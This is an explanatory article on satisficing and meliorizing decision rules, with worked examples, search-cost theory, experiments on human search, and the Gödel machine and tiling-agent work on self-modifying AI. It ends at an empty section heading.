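# Satisficing and meliorizing: two decision rules for agents that do not maximize

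## Options, utility, aspirations and the status quo

Satisficing and meliorizing are two decision rules that serve as alternatives to maximizing. Maximizing means choosing an option that is at least as good as every other available option, and much of economics and decision theory treats it as the model of rational choice. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A satisficing agent accepts an option because it meets a threshold for being good enough, while a meliorizing agent accepts an option because it is better than what the agent would otherwise do.

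Economists and psychologists have studied satisficing since the 1950s. Meliorizing is a much newer term, from research on computer programs that rewrite themselves. Both rules spare the agent from comparing every option with every other. A satisficer accepts an option that meets its aspiration level, while a meliorizer accepts one that improves on the status quo, so an option can pass one rule and fail the other.

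### Options, outcomes and expected utility

An option is anything the agent can choose, such as a single act, a plan, a policy for a whole class of situations or, if the agent is a program that can rewrite itself, a new version of its own code. Each option leads to an outcome, which the agent usually cannot predict with certainty. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals, which need not be selfish.

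Suppose a woman has a job interview across town and cares only about when she arrives. She gives arriving on time a utility of 100, arriving late 40 and missing the interview 0. She plans to take the bus, but there are other ways to go, with these chances:

| Option | On time (100) | Late (40) | Missed (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift from a colleague | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50 |
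| Bus (her present plan) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 66 |
| Bicycle | 55% | 45% | 0% | 73 |
| Train | 70% | 20% | 10% | 78 |
| Taxi | 90% | 5% | 5% | 92 |

The last column shows each option's expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. For the bus it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 66. In general, if option *a* can lead to outcomes *s*, each with probability P(*s*) given *a* and utility V(*s*), the expected utility of *a* is the sum of P(*s*) × V(*s*) over those outcomes. A maximizer chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so she calls a taxi.

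The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If she thought arriving late was nearly as good as arriving on time, she might give it a utility of 80. She would still rank the three outcomes as before, but the bicycle would score 91 and the train 86.

An agent could also want something other than the highest average from an option. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists the highest-average rule beside a more cautious classical rule, "max-min", under which the agent assumes that the worst will happen and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under max-min she would take the bicycle, the only option that cannot make her miss the interview. Maximizing without further qualification means maximizing expected utility.

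### Why a bounded agent cannot compare everything

With five options and three outcomes, the woman has no reason not to maximize. But to know that the taxi is best, she must know something about every alternative, and one she has overlooked, such as a neighbour with a motorcycle, could be better. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate can stop looking because no result beats a win. In most decisions, though, nothing marks an option as unbeatable, so the agent has to examine all the alternatives.

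Chess is the standard illustration of how large the set of options can get. In principle, a player could play perfectly by following every legal continuation to its end, noting whether it is a win, a draw or a loss, and working backwards to the move that secures the best result against any reply. In *Satisficing*, a survey of sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) repeat Claude Shannon's estimate of about 10¹²⁰ possible games, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A machine that checked a billion billion games a second would need some 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Short cuts reduce the work a good deal, but not to an amount that any existing machine could finish.

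A bounded agent has too little time, knowledge or computing power to evaluate every option. All real agents are bounded, and chess is in some ways an easier case. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists the classical model's assumptions: the agent knows all its alternatives, knows or can compute their consequences, is certain of its present and future values for those consequences, and can compare them on one consistent scale. A chess player knows her legal moves and is certain that she prefers a win to a draw, so she falls short only in computing the consequences.

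The remaining assumptions can fail too. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The two managers appeared to agree on the programme's aims but quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the return on a little more spending in one activity against the return in the other. More computing power would not have helped them do this, because they had no way of measuring either return and they disagreed about what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children played together under adult guidance.

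Artinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between intractable and ill-defined problems. Chess is well defined but intractable, because no mind or machine can work through all the possibilities. Planning a picnic, an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage, is ill defined, because nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand. Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, held that the theory did not apply to either kind of problem. But where the options are few and the probabilities known, Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. The case for a simpler rule therefore applies to bounded agents in hard situations, and does not excuse the woman with five ways across town from considering the taxi.

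The simpler rules are attractive because an agent can apply them to one or two options at a time. The agent can establish that an option is good enough by evaluating only that option, and that it is an improvement by evaluating it and the present plan. An overlooked alternative cannot make either finding false.

Simon noted that practitioners of linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under limits, already separated two tasks. The first is to find a feasible plan, such as a mobilization plan that uses no more workers or steel than the country has. The second, which is harder, is to find the best feasible plan. If the planner replaces "as much output as possible" with "at least this much output", the output requirement becomes another limit, like those on workers and steel, and the planner only has to do the first task.

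Simon also tried the idea on chess. A player can look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, check it against the opponent's possible replies, and try another move if one of the replies spoils it. This avoids scoring every position. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he used this method on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The experiment was small and informal, and he noted that the method saves labour only if a fair share of won positions can be recognized as won.

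Satisficing saves less effort when acceptable options are rare, because the agent may have to go through a great many before it finds one. Evaluating even a single option can also be hard, since the expected utility of a chess move depends on everything that might follow it. Considering fewer options doesn't remove this second difficulty if the rule still needs an exact expected utility for each one. Simon therefore proposed making the evaluation coarser as well, so that the player sorts positions into won, drawn and lost instead of giving each a finely graded score.

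### Two standards for a single option

To judge an option without surveying the rest, an agent needs a standard to compare it with. The aspiration level is the value an option must reach to count as good enough. Simon's example was a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so only offers of at least that amount are good enough.

The natural objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, yet no sensible seller is indifferent between them. Simon's most direct answer is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers arrive one after another and he may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. Another answer is that money above a certain sum may add so little to the seller's satisfaction that dividing offers into "enough" and "not enough" is a fair approximation. Neither answer applies to a seller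 who has both offers at once and wants the extra $9,000, and he should take the higher one.

The other standard is the status quo, the plan, policy or program that the agent will follow if it accepts nothing new. The status quo can involve action, as when the woman takes the bus or a self-modifying program keeps running its present code. For Simon's house seller, it is keeping the house. Simon wrote that a psychologist would set the lowest acceptable price at the seller's aspiration level, whereas an economist would set it at the price that leaves him indifferent between selling and not selling. These prices can differ widely. A seller who would be slightly better off selling at $11,000 than keeping the house may still hold out for $15,000.

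In the interview example, the two standards can permit different choices. Suppose the woman's aspiration level is 75 and she plans to take the bus, at 66. The bicycle, at 73, is better than the bus but below her aspiration level, so a meliorizing agent would switch to it and a satisficing agent would not. Now suppose she has already booked the taxi, at 92. The train, at 78, meets her aspiration level but is worse than the taxi, so a satisficing rule permits her to switch to the train and a meliorizing rule forbids it. Which rule permits more options therefore depends on where the threshold lies and how good the present plan is.

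Both rules also leave out where the options come from. The suggester is the part of an agent that proposes options for the decision rule to accept or reject. It might be a fast and unreliable search procedure, a list of things that worked before, or a friend with ideas. Simon allowed for it by distinguishing all the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers. When someone sells a house, the market is the suggester, and buyers turn up in an order that the seller does not control. A chess player's own thinking determines the order in which moves come up, and Simon conceded that nobody had a theory to predict it.

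A decision rule can only partly make up for a bad suggester, because rejecting poor proposals doesn't supply good ones. If nobody suggests the taxi, a satisficing woman with a threshold of 75 will take the train, and a meliorizing one may stop at the bicycle. Two agents with the same goals and the same rule can end up with very different outcomes because different options occurred to them, or the same options occurred in a different order.

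### Where the words come from

The term "aspiration level" is older than either rule. Artinger and colleagues trace it to German psychology, where Tamara Dembo used *Anspruchsniveau* in 1931, and to Kurt Lewin, who put it into English in 1935. Simon took the idea from this work. His 1955 paper describes choice by aspiration level at length, but he introduced the word "satisfice" only in a companion paper the following year. Economists were slow to take an interest, and Artinger and colleagues found only 35 citations of the 1955 paper up to 1969. The paper gained recognition in the 1970s, and Simon's Nobel Memorial Prize in 1978 brought more economists and psychologists to the subject.

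The term "meliorizing", from the Latin *melior*, "better", came out of a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in April 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used it that year in their paper on self-modifying agents, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent is one whose decision system will approve building another agent much like itself. Section 8 of the paper, which deals with bounded agents, compares maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing. The word stayed in use at MIRI, where Soares (2014) looked for conditions under which one can construct a "tiling meliorizer" in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*.

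Yudkowsky (2013) thought none of the three rules was adequate, writing in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of the draft, that "maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak and Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified". The swapping criterion is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's version of the meliorizing rule, in which a program replaces its own code once it has proved the replacement better. Yudkowsky still saw a use for maximization as an ideal. A recipe for perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, but someone who cannot state the recipe has no hope of building the machine. Similarly, maximizing remains the standard for judging rules that an agent can actually follow.

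His complaint that satisficing is too weak bears on what a rule permits when the stakes are high. The Arbital article *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)* gives the example of an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If the only outcomes are complete success, with a utility of 1, and disaster, with a utility of 0, that agent will approve a policy with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster even if a safer policy was available. Most people would accept those odds for a job interview but not for the safety of a city. Meliorizing raises the same concern, since an improvement on a dangerous plan may be dangerous too. There is also the question of whether an agent that keeps accepting improvements ever achieves its goals or stops well short of them.

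## Satisficing, or accepting whatever meets a threshold

Simon's 1955 rule is a search procedure. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, takes the first that reaches the level, and stops. As Artinger and colleagues summarize it, an agent that finds nothing acceptable within a fixed period changes the level and keeps searching.

With an aspiration level of 75, the woman with the interview will take the train or the taxi, whichever she thinks of first. But she will never take an option worse than one she has already rejected, because everything she rejected fell below 75. A satisficer with a fixed level therefore ends up with the best option she has seen so far. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later preferred "best so far" to "good enough" as a summary of his idea.

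An agent may find that no option meets its threshold. It can then lower the threshold or look for options it had not considered, and Simon called agents more persistent the more they relied on looking further. He had seen people look for new options even when the problem did not allow it. He gave friends and students a business problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the choices he had given them and tried to invent safer ones.

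An agent can also set a separate threshold for each thing it cares about. Someone comparing two jobs may want a good salary, a pleasant climate and some prestige, but not know how much salary a better climate is worth. They would need to know that to maximize, but they can satisfice by setting a minimum for each. Simon's companion paper of 1956 applies the idea to a simple organism with several needs. As Artinger and colleagues describe it, the organism has very limited mental powers but survives by satisficing. It looks for a path that meets all its needs to a set level, without working out which path is best.

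### What has to reach the threshold

An offer for a house has a known value, so the seller can compare it with his aspiration level. Most options have uncertain outcomes, so the rule must also specify what has to reach that level. In a 1953 draft of his paper, Simon wrote that the agent could require every possible outcome to reach the level, require only the expected utility to reach it, or require the chance of falling short to be small. The version he published two years later kept only the first requirement.

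Other rules called satisficing differ more deeply. For example, an agent might have a threshold of 9 and three options. Option A gives a utility of 9 for certain, option B gives 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and option C gives 8 for certain.

| Option | Expected utility | Chance of reaching 9 | Expected utility, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| B | 10 | 10% | 0.9 |
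| C | 8 | 0% | 8 |

An agent that satisfices on expected utility accepts any option whose expected utility is at least 9, so it may take either A or B. An agent that wants the highest chance of reaching 9 must take A. An agent that caps utility at 9, counting every better outcome as 9, and then picks the option with the highest average must also take A. B does badly under the cap because the 100 that made it attractive now counts as only 9. Without A, the agent that wants the best chance of reaching 9 would gamble on B, since C cannot reach 9, while the agent with the cap would choose C.

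Both of these agents still maximize, but they maximize a different quantity from the original utility. Artinger and colleagues point out that maximizing the chance of success is the same as maximizing the average of a step function, which is worth 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. In one of the earliest models of this kind, which Borch published in 1968, a decision-maker tries to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible. Such an agent still has to compare all its options, and it always prefers a 99.9% chance of reaching the threshold to a 99% chance. It has a free choice only when options tie, for instance when several are certain to reach 9. The agent that satisfices on expected utility has a free choice whenever more than one option passes, and it can stop comparing as soon as it finds an option that passes.

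The online discussion *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* found only a trivial way to describe a satisficer as maximizing some other quantity. One can assign a utility of 1 to any world in which the agent acts exactly as the satisficer would, and 0 to every other world. The same method can describe any behaviour as maximizing, so it explains nothing about satisficing in particular. One participant complained that the satisficing rule is underspecified, because it doesn't settle what the agent does when every option meets the threshold. Simon's answer, to take the first one examined, works for an agent that comes across its options in some order. It is less helpful when the agent can see them all at once. The rule then permits any of them, which matters a good deal if some are harmful.

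### Maximizing with the cost of search counted

Economists who defend maximizing can reply to Simon that looking at options takes time and effort, so an agent that stops early may be maximizing its gain after subtracting the time and effort of the search. George Stigler popularized this approach in 1961, and it leads to a rule that closely resembles satisficing.

Suppose a searcher already holds an option worth *x* and can look at one more at a cost of *c*. She knows the distribution from which options come, and she can always go back to the one she holds. If the new option is worth *z*, she gains *z* − *x* when *z* is the larger and nothing otherwise. Another look is worth its cost as long as the average gain is greater than *c*. The average gain shrinks as *x* grows, so there is a single value *R* at which the two are equal:

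E[max(*z* − *R*, 0)] = *c*

Economists call *R* the reservation value. The searcher should continue while her best option is worth less than *R* and stop once it is worth more. She needs to consider only one look at a time, because the value of her best option can only go up, so if another look is not worthwhile now, it will not become worthwhile later.

If options are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the best one so far is worth *R*, the average gain from examining another is (100 − *R*)²/200. The reservation value is the *R* at which this gain equals the search cost. It is 80 when the search cost is 2 and 60 when the search cost is 8, however many options remain unseen. Someone watching a searcher take the first option worth at least 80 could not tell whether she had solved this equation or simply decided that 80 was good enough.

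Simon did a similar calculation in the appendix to his 1955 paper. His house seller cannot go back to an offer he has refused, and each day he sets a price at which he will accept. The best acceptance price for any day is the sale price he can expect if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices optimally. He can find it by working backwards from a day on which he is sure to sell. Suppose he gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must accept the third. The third offer will average $15,000, so on the second day he should accept anything above $15,000. He then has an even chance of selling that day, at an average of $17,500, and otherwise can expect $15,000. Before the second day, he can therefore expect an average of $16,250, so that is his best acceptance price for the first day.

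The best strategy in a puzzle called the secretary problem is also a threshold rule. An employer interviews candidates in random order, can only rank each against those already seen, and cannot return to anyone she has passed over. According to Artinger and colleagues, she is most likely to hire the best candidate if she interviews about 37% of them without hiring, then hires the first who is better than all of those.

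So the ideal searcher often behaves like a satisficer, but this doesn't show that satisficers search ideally. Simon gave his calculation partly to show how much information it requires. The seller can use an acceptance price without knowing anything about future offers, but to find the best acceptance price he needs nearly complete information about the chances of every offer in every later period. Simon thought that real agents generally lack this information and also don't know the cost of finding further options.

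Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, gives the example of a shopper choosing toothpaste. She could keep trying brands until another trial was no longer worth the trouble. To know when to stop, she would have to find out how likely she was to come across a better brand, and the difference between brands is too small to justify that research. If she settles for a rough idea of when to stop, she is satisficing about the stopping point. According to *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to Stigler's rule on similar grounds, arguing that weighing the costs of search against its benefits can take more knowledge and computation than the unlimited rationality the rule was meant to replace.

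Schmidtz concludes that the two ways of stopping differ even when they lead to the same choice, because they need different information and the agent stops for different reasons. They can also lead to different choices. When the cost of a look rises from 2 to 8, the ideal searcher in the example must lower her threshold from 80 to 60. A satisficer who set her threshold at 80 because she had hoped for that much may keep it there.

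### Choosing less than the best

Search costs cannot explain satisficing in what Schmidtz calls a static choice, where the agent already has all the options in front of her and has ranked them. In a sequential choice, she has to look for options and judge them as she goes. A customer walking down a cafeteria line can sensibly take the first meal that is tasty and balanced enough, but it is much harder to see why someone with two meals in front of her would take the one she likes less.

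The philosopher Michael Slote thought that choosing less than the best could be rational. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), which Schmidtz quotes at length, Slote describes a man who has to sell his house and accepts the first good offer, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. The man isn't worried that the buyer will back out, and he doesn't particularly dislike haggling. He may simply be "moderate or modest in what he wants or needs".

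Schmidtz replies with the case that Simon's answers left open, in which a seller who wants more money has two satisfactory offers at once, $200,000 and $210,000. The seller cannot justify taking the lower offer on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too. Whatever makes him rank the higher offer first is also a reason to take it. Slote answered that rational people do not always need a reason to choose one thing over another. A woman may grab a blouse from her closet, for example, without being able to say why she chose that one. Schmidtz agrees that she need not be irrational, but he thinks she has a reason not to deliberate, such as being late for a train when any blouse will do. He also suspects that Slote's house seller seems sensible because in real housing markets someone who refuses a good offer may not get another. Slote stipulated that waiting carries no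 risk, so he cannot rely on that impression.

For Schmidtz, the satisficer serves a larger aim. A person who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible should not try to get the best of everything, because the months she spends looking for the perfect house are lost to her work and her family. She can limit the search by setting a deadline and taking the best house she has found by then, or by deciding what would be good enough and stopping when she finds it. Schmidtz suspects that the threshold works better when she knows exactly what she wants. His colleague Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85% of them, and he bought it and stayed.

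This account also covers the man with modest wants. If he prefers a modest sum, then $200,000 is the better offer by his own goals, and he is choosing the best option. Schmidtz's objection still applies if he prefers the larger sum. It holds for static choices, where the agent can see that one option is better and would lose nothing by taking it.

Some choices have no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day always leaves him better off. If he always waits, he never drinks it. He is better off picking a day, such as New Year's Eve, but he cannot defend that day as the best one. Schmidtz allows that life as a whole can be like this. Someone torn between fighting for a cause and staying with a family may find that no choice is best overall. A satisficer may still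 serve a larger aim in such a case, but that aim cannot be to get the most.

### How people search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave New York University students choices with a known right answer. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a series of additions and subtractions, which the students had to work out. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, all with three operations or all with seven. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time, which lost them an average of $3.12 a round. The failure rate ranged from 7% with 10 three-operation options to 65% with 40 seven-operation options.

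We cannot tell from a final choice alone why someone stopped looking. In a second experiment, with 76 students, the researchers therefore recorded each student's selection as it changed. Students could switch at any time within two minutes, but only the selection they held at a random moment counted, and they didn't learn which moment until afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep the best amount they had found so far selected.

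Most switches went from a lower amount to a higher one, as one would expect of people working out one option at a time. The researchers then estimated the value at which students stopped searching:

| Options on screen | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold at these levels fits about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple options and about 78% with complicated ones, against 50% for stopping at random. Caplin and colleagues also tested two other explanations. One was that students searched for a fixed time, but then those who found a large amount right away would have kept looking, and they stopped quickly. The other was that students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes. Under the best-fitting model of this kind, they would have missed the best option in 44%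 of the hardest rounds, but they missed it in 81%.

The results give less support to the idea that students had calculated the best threshold. As the theory of optimal search predicts, they set lower thresholds for complicated options, which take more effort to examine. But they also set higher thresholds when there were more options, although in the theory the number of options makes no difference. In the untimed experiment, the threshold for simple options rose from $10.05 with 10 options on the screen to $16.38 with 40. By the reservation-value equation, a student who cared only about average winnings would choose the lower threshold if examining an option took about 32 cents' worth of effort, and the higher one if it took about 6 cents' worth, yet the arithmetic was equally hard in both cases.

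The second experiment gave students a further reason to adjust their thresholds. As a round went on, a new selection became less likely to count, so the best threshold fell. Caplin and colleagues found little evidence that students lowered theirs. The researchers suggest that students may have been following a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon proposed, but they also consider that people may search too much when there are many options. Their estimates assume that all students facing the same kind of screen shared one threshold, and this assumption fitted a few students very poorly.

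Results from other experiments are mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. The subjects were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and they stopped searching in a way that combined features of satisficing and optimal search. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

The studies that Artinger and colleagues review consistently show that people generally choose the best option they have seen but miss better ones they have not seen. With practice, people can come close to the optimal stopping rule, so the students' thresholds may partly reflect their inexperience with the task. In versions of the secretary problem, people tend to stop too early to have the best chance of finding the top candidate, but this is a mistake only if they would accept no one else. Todd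 and Miller showed in 1999 that someone who wants a good candidate on average should search for less time.

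## Meliorizing, or accepting whatever beats the status quo

A satisficer can stop looking once it finds an acceptable option, but a meliorizer has no such stopping point, because after each switch it compares the next option with its improved position. The most precise statements of the rule come from computer science, where the agent is a program deciding whether to replace its own code.

### The Gödel machine

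*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a mathematical formula that refers to itself in 1931.

The machine starts with two routines. One interacts with the outside world using an ordinary, probably mediocre method, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also stores a list of axioms, which are statements its proofs can assume. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware, what the starting program is, how the environment may respond, what resources each action uses and what the machine's goal is. In the standard version, the goal is to maximize expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

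The proof searcher runs a great many small programs that each try to build a proof, and it can give the shorter ones more time. Such a program can also write out a candidate rewrite. Every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so no false theorem can get in as long as the axioms are sound. The machine is looking for a proof that ends in a "target theorem":

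*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

Here *u* is the expected utility, given the state of the machine and its surroundings. When the machine finds such a proof, it checks that it still has time to act before *t*, because the theorem compares the two choices only at that moment. It then changes a single bit from 0 to 1, waits for *t* to pass and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may even replace the proof searcher or the utility function, though the machine must first prove that the change is useful by its present utility function.

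A proof of this kind only has to establish which choice is worth more, without establishing how much either is worth. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take only a moment to install, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without working out the total reward in either case. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that starts with a method that needs a very long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever always brings the highest reward. A short proof could show that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

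The machine also misses some improvements because it requires proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a rewrite can be better even if the machine cannot prove it. Other improvements can be proved, but only with more time or memory than the machine has. Schmidhuber is not much troubled by this because he thinks people could do little with an improvement whose value nobody can prove. But people often adopt unproven improvements based on trials and experience, and an agent that relied on estimates could do the same, at the risk of being wrong.

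### The general rule

The rule does not depend on an agent rewriting itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply it to an agent that makes one observation and then chooses one action of any kind. The agent has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action for each observation, and a suggester, which tries to do better. If the agent observes *o*, the suggester may propose an action *a* together with a proof that

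EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback action)

where EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, carries out *a*. If the proof contains a mistake, or the suggester comes up with nothing, the agent carries out the fallback action.

So the agent can use a suggester it does not trust. However bad the proposals are, the agent does at least as well as the fallback policy in expectation, provided that whatever its logic can prove is true. Soares calls such an agent a "meliorizing suggester-verifier". If the agent relies on estimates instead of proofs, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates. The woman on her way to an interview gains by switching from the bus, at 66, to the train, at 78, if those scores are right. If she has overrated the train by 20 points, its true score is 58 and switching leaves her worse off.

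The agent also has to allow for the chance that the switch goes wrong. Soares considers an agent that tries to install a new program and may fail because of a hardware fault, a cosmic ray or interference from another agent. The agent should then compare the fallback with the expected value of the attempt. Suppose the current program is worth 66 and the new one 80, but one attempt in five leaves a program worth nothing. The attempt is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64, so the agent should keep its current program.

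### Better, or at least as good

Schmidhuber's target theorem requires the new option to be better than the status quo, whereas Fallenstein and Soares require it only to be at least as good. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version that differs only in using ≥ instead of >. Soares describes the rule as requiring "more expected utility", but his formula uses ≥.

The two forms differ only in how they treat ties. If programs A and B have the same expected utility, the weak form permits an agent to replace A with B, then B with A, and so on without end. Under the strict form, each program the agent accepts has a higher expected utility than the one before, so the agent cannot return to an earlier program unless its assessment of that program has changed. In practice, the weak form usually prevents endless swaps too, because switching uses resources. If a swap takes time in which the machine could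 have earned reward, swapping has a lower expected utility than keeping the current program, and both forms forbid it.

The weak form is still useful because it lets an agent hand its work over to an exact copy of itself. The strict form would never approve this, since the copy is no better than the agent. Fallenstein and Soares want their agent to be able to justify small changes that leave most of its design intact, and they treat leaving the code alone as a rewrite whose new program is identical to the old one. The weak form allows such changes. An agent can have this freedom without the endless swaps if it breaks ties in favour of what it already has, unless it has a separate reason to switch.

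### Five offers

A small example shows how meliorizing and satisficing differ. An agent holds something worth 30 and receives offers worth 40, 55, 52, 90 and 70, one at a time. A refused offer does not come back. The table lists what a meliorizer and a satisficer would each hold after each offer.

| After the offer of | Satisficer, threshold 50 | Satisficer, threshold 95 | Meliorizer | Meliorizer allowed one switch |
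|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 55 | 55 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| 52 | 55 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| 90 | 55 | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| 70 | 55 | 30 | 90 | 40 |

The satisficer with a threshold of 50 stops at 55 and never looks at the 90. With a threshold of 95, it rejects every option and keeps its 30, unless it lowers the threshold as Simon allowed. The meliorizer accepts 40, 55 and 90 and ends with the best of the five. But if it can switch only once, it switches to the 40 and cannot take the 90 later.

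If the meliorizer can switch freely, it ends up with the best offer whatever the order, since it always holds the best option it has seen. If it can switch only once, it takes whichever offer comes first, because all five beat 30, and it averages 61.4 over all possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 50 takes the first of the four offers that pass and averages 66.75. One with a threshold of 80 gets the 90 every time. A well-set threshold therefore does better when the agent cannot undo its choice, although the agent needs some idea of what is on offer to set it well.

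Costly switching falls between these cases. If each switch costs 12, a meliorizer that counts the cost turns down the first offer, because 40 − 12 is less than 30. It accepts 55 and later 90, which leaves it with 66 after the cost of two switches. Had it waited for the 90, it would have had 78, so the first switch turned out to be a waste, even though both switches were improvements at the time.

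### A threshold that moves

A meliorizer makes the same choices as a satisficer that keeps looking after each acceptance and always sets its threshold to the value of the status quo. In the example, this threshold starts at 30 and rises to 40, 55 and then 90 as the agent accepts offers. The match is exact for the weak form of meliorizing, but the strict form requires an option to exceed the threshold, not just reach it.

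The moving threshold is informative, unlike the trivial description of a satisficer as a maximizer, because anyone who knows the status quo's value can predict which offers the agent will accept.

A satisficer may set its threshold by what it needs or hopes for, regardless of what it has at the moment. A meliorizer's threshold is the value of what it already has, so it can fall as well as rise. Suppose the woman hears that her bus is running late, which cuts its value from 66 to 45. The lift from her colleague, at 50, was worse than the bus and is now better, so as a meliorizer she would accept it. As a satisficer with a fixed threshold of 75, she would refuse the lift either way. So even when two meliorizers have identical goals, the one that is worse off will accept some offers that the other would turn down.

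The similar word "meliority" has a separate history in writing about satisficing. In *Meliority*, a chapter of his book on satisficing in games and decisions, Stirling (2003) takes up the complaint that Simon's aspiration levels condone deliberately settling for less than the ideal. He holds that falling short of a standard should spur people to perform better and does not justify lowering the standard. *Satisficing equilibria* proposes making "good enough" as precise as "best" through comparisons that do not depend on optimization. This work is about defining satisficing better, whereas the meliorizing rule is about when to replace a present plan. A meliorizer escapes the complaint against Simon in one respect, because it never treats any level as enough, but it may still accept something far from ideal if its present position is bad.

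### What counts as the status quo

To apply the rule, an agent has to know what it would do if it accepted nothing. At least three answers are reasonable, and they lead to different choices.

Fallenstein and Soares suggest doing nothing as a starting point for a powerful AI system, because its designers may not know how to write a policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but doing nothing is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". But an agent that always compares its options with doing nothing has a fixed threshold, which does not protect what it has gained since. If doing nothing is worth 30, all five offers are improvements on it, so the agent may accept each in turn, giving up 55 for 52 and 90 for 70. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. For a driver on a motorway, it means letting go of the wheel, so many bad manoeuvres would count as improvements.

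The second answer is the agent's current plan, including whatever it has accepted so far. This was the standard in the table of offers, and it prevents the agent from trading 90 for 70.

For Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the status quo is to keep running the present program, which continues to search for better rewrites. A rewrite therefore has to beat the prospect of everything the machine might find later. This comparison is the basis for Schmidhuber's claim that each switch is globally optimal.

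The difference matters most when the agent can switch only once. Suppose it knows that five offers are coming and that each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. It should take the fifth offer if it is worth more than 30, so its expected value just before that offer is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 65 = 54.5. It should therefore take the fourth offer only if it is worth more than that. Working backwards, it should require about 65 from the third offer, 71 from the second and 75 from the first. With these standards it refuses 40, 55 and 52 and takes the 90.

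| Status quo | If the agent can switch freely | If it can switch once |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Takes all five, ends with 70 | Takes 40 |
| Present plan | Takes 40, 55 and 90 | Takes 40 |
| Present plan and continued search | Takes 40, 55 and 90 | Waits for 90 |

When switching is free, the last two answers agree, because the agent can accept 40 and carry on looking.

The agent that waits for 90 does better, but like Simon's house seller it needs to know how many offers are coming and what they are likely to be worth. An agent that compares an offer only with its present plan doesn't need this information. So the more fully an agent includes future search in its status quo, the closer meliorizing comes to requiring as much information as maximizing.

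Fallenstein and Soares find a further difficulty for an agent that insists on proof. By a theorem of Gödel's, the agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, and anything is provable in an inconsistent logic. So the agent cannot prove that waiting won't lead it to a faulty proof in favour of the best possible policy, which it would then adopt. They conclude that it cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than waiting. Schmidhuber's lever seems to be an exception, because a machine that could already be earning the highest possible reward loses something by waiting, even if it later adopts a perfect policy. But few real decisions include an option that nothing could improve on.

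### Options the agent cannot rank

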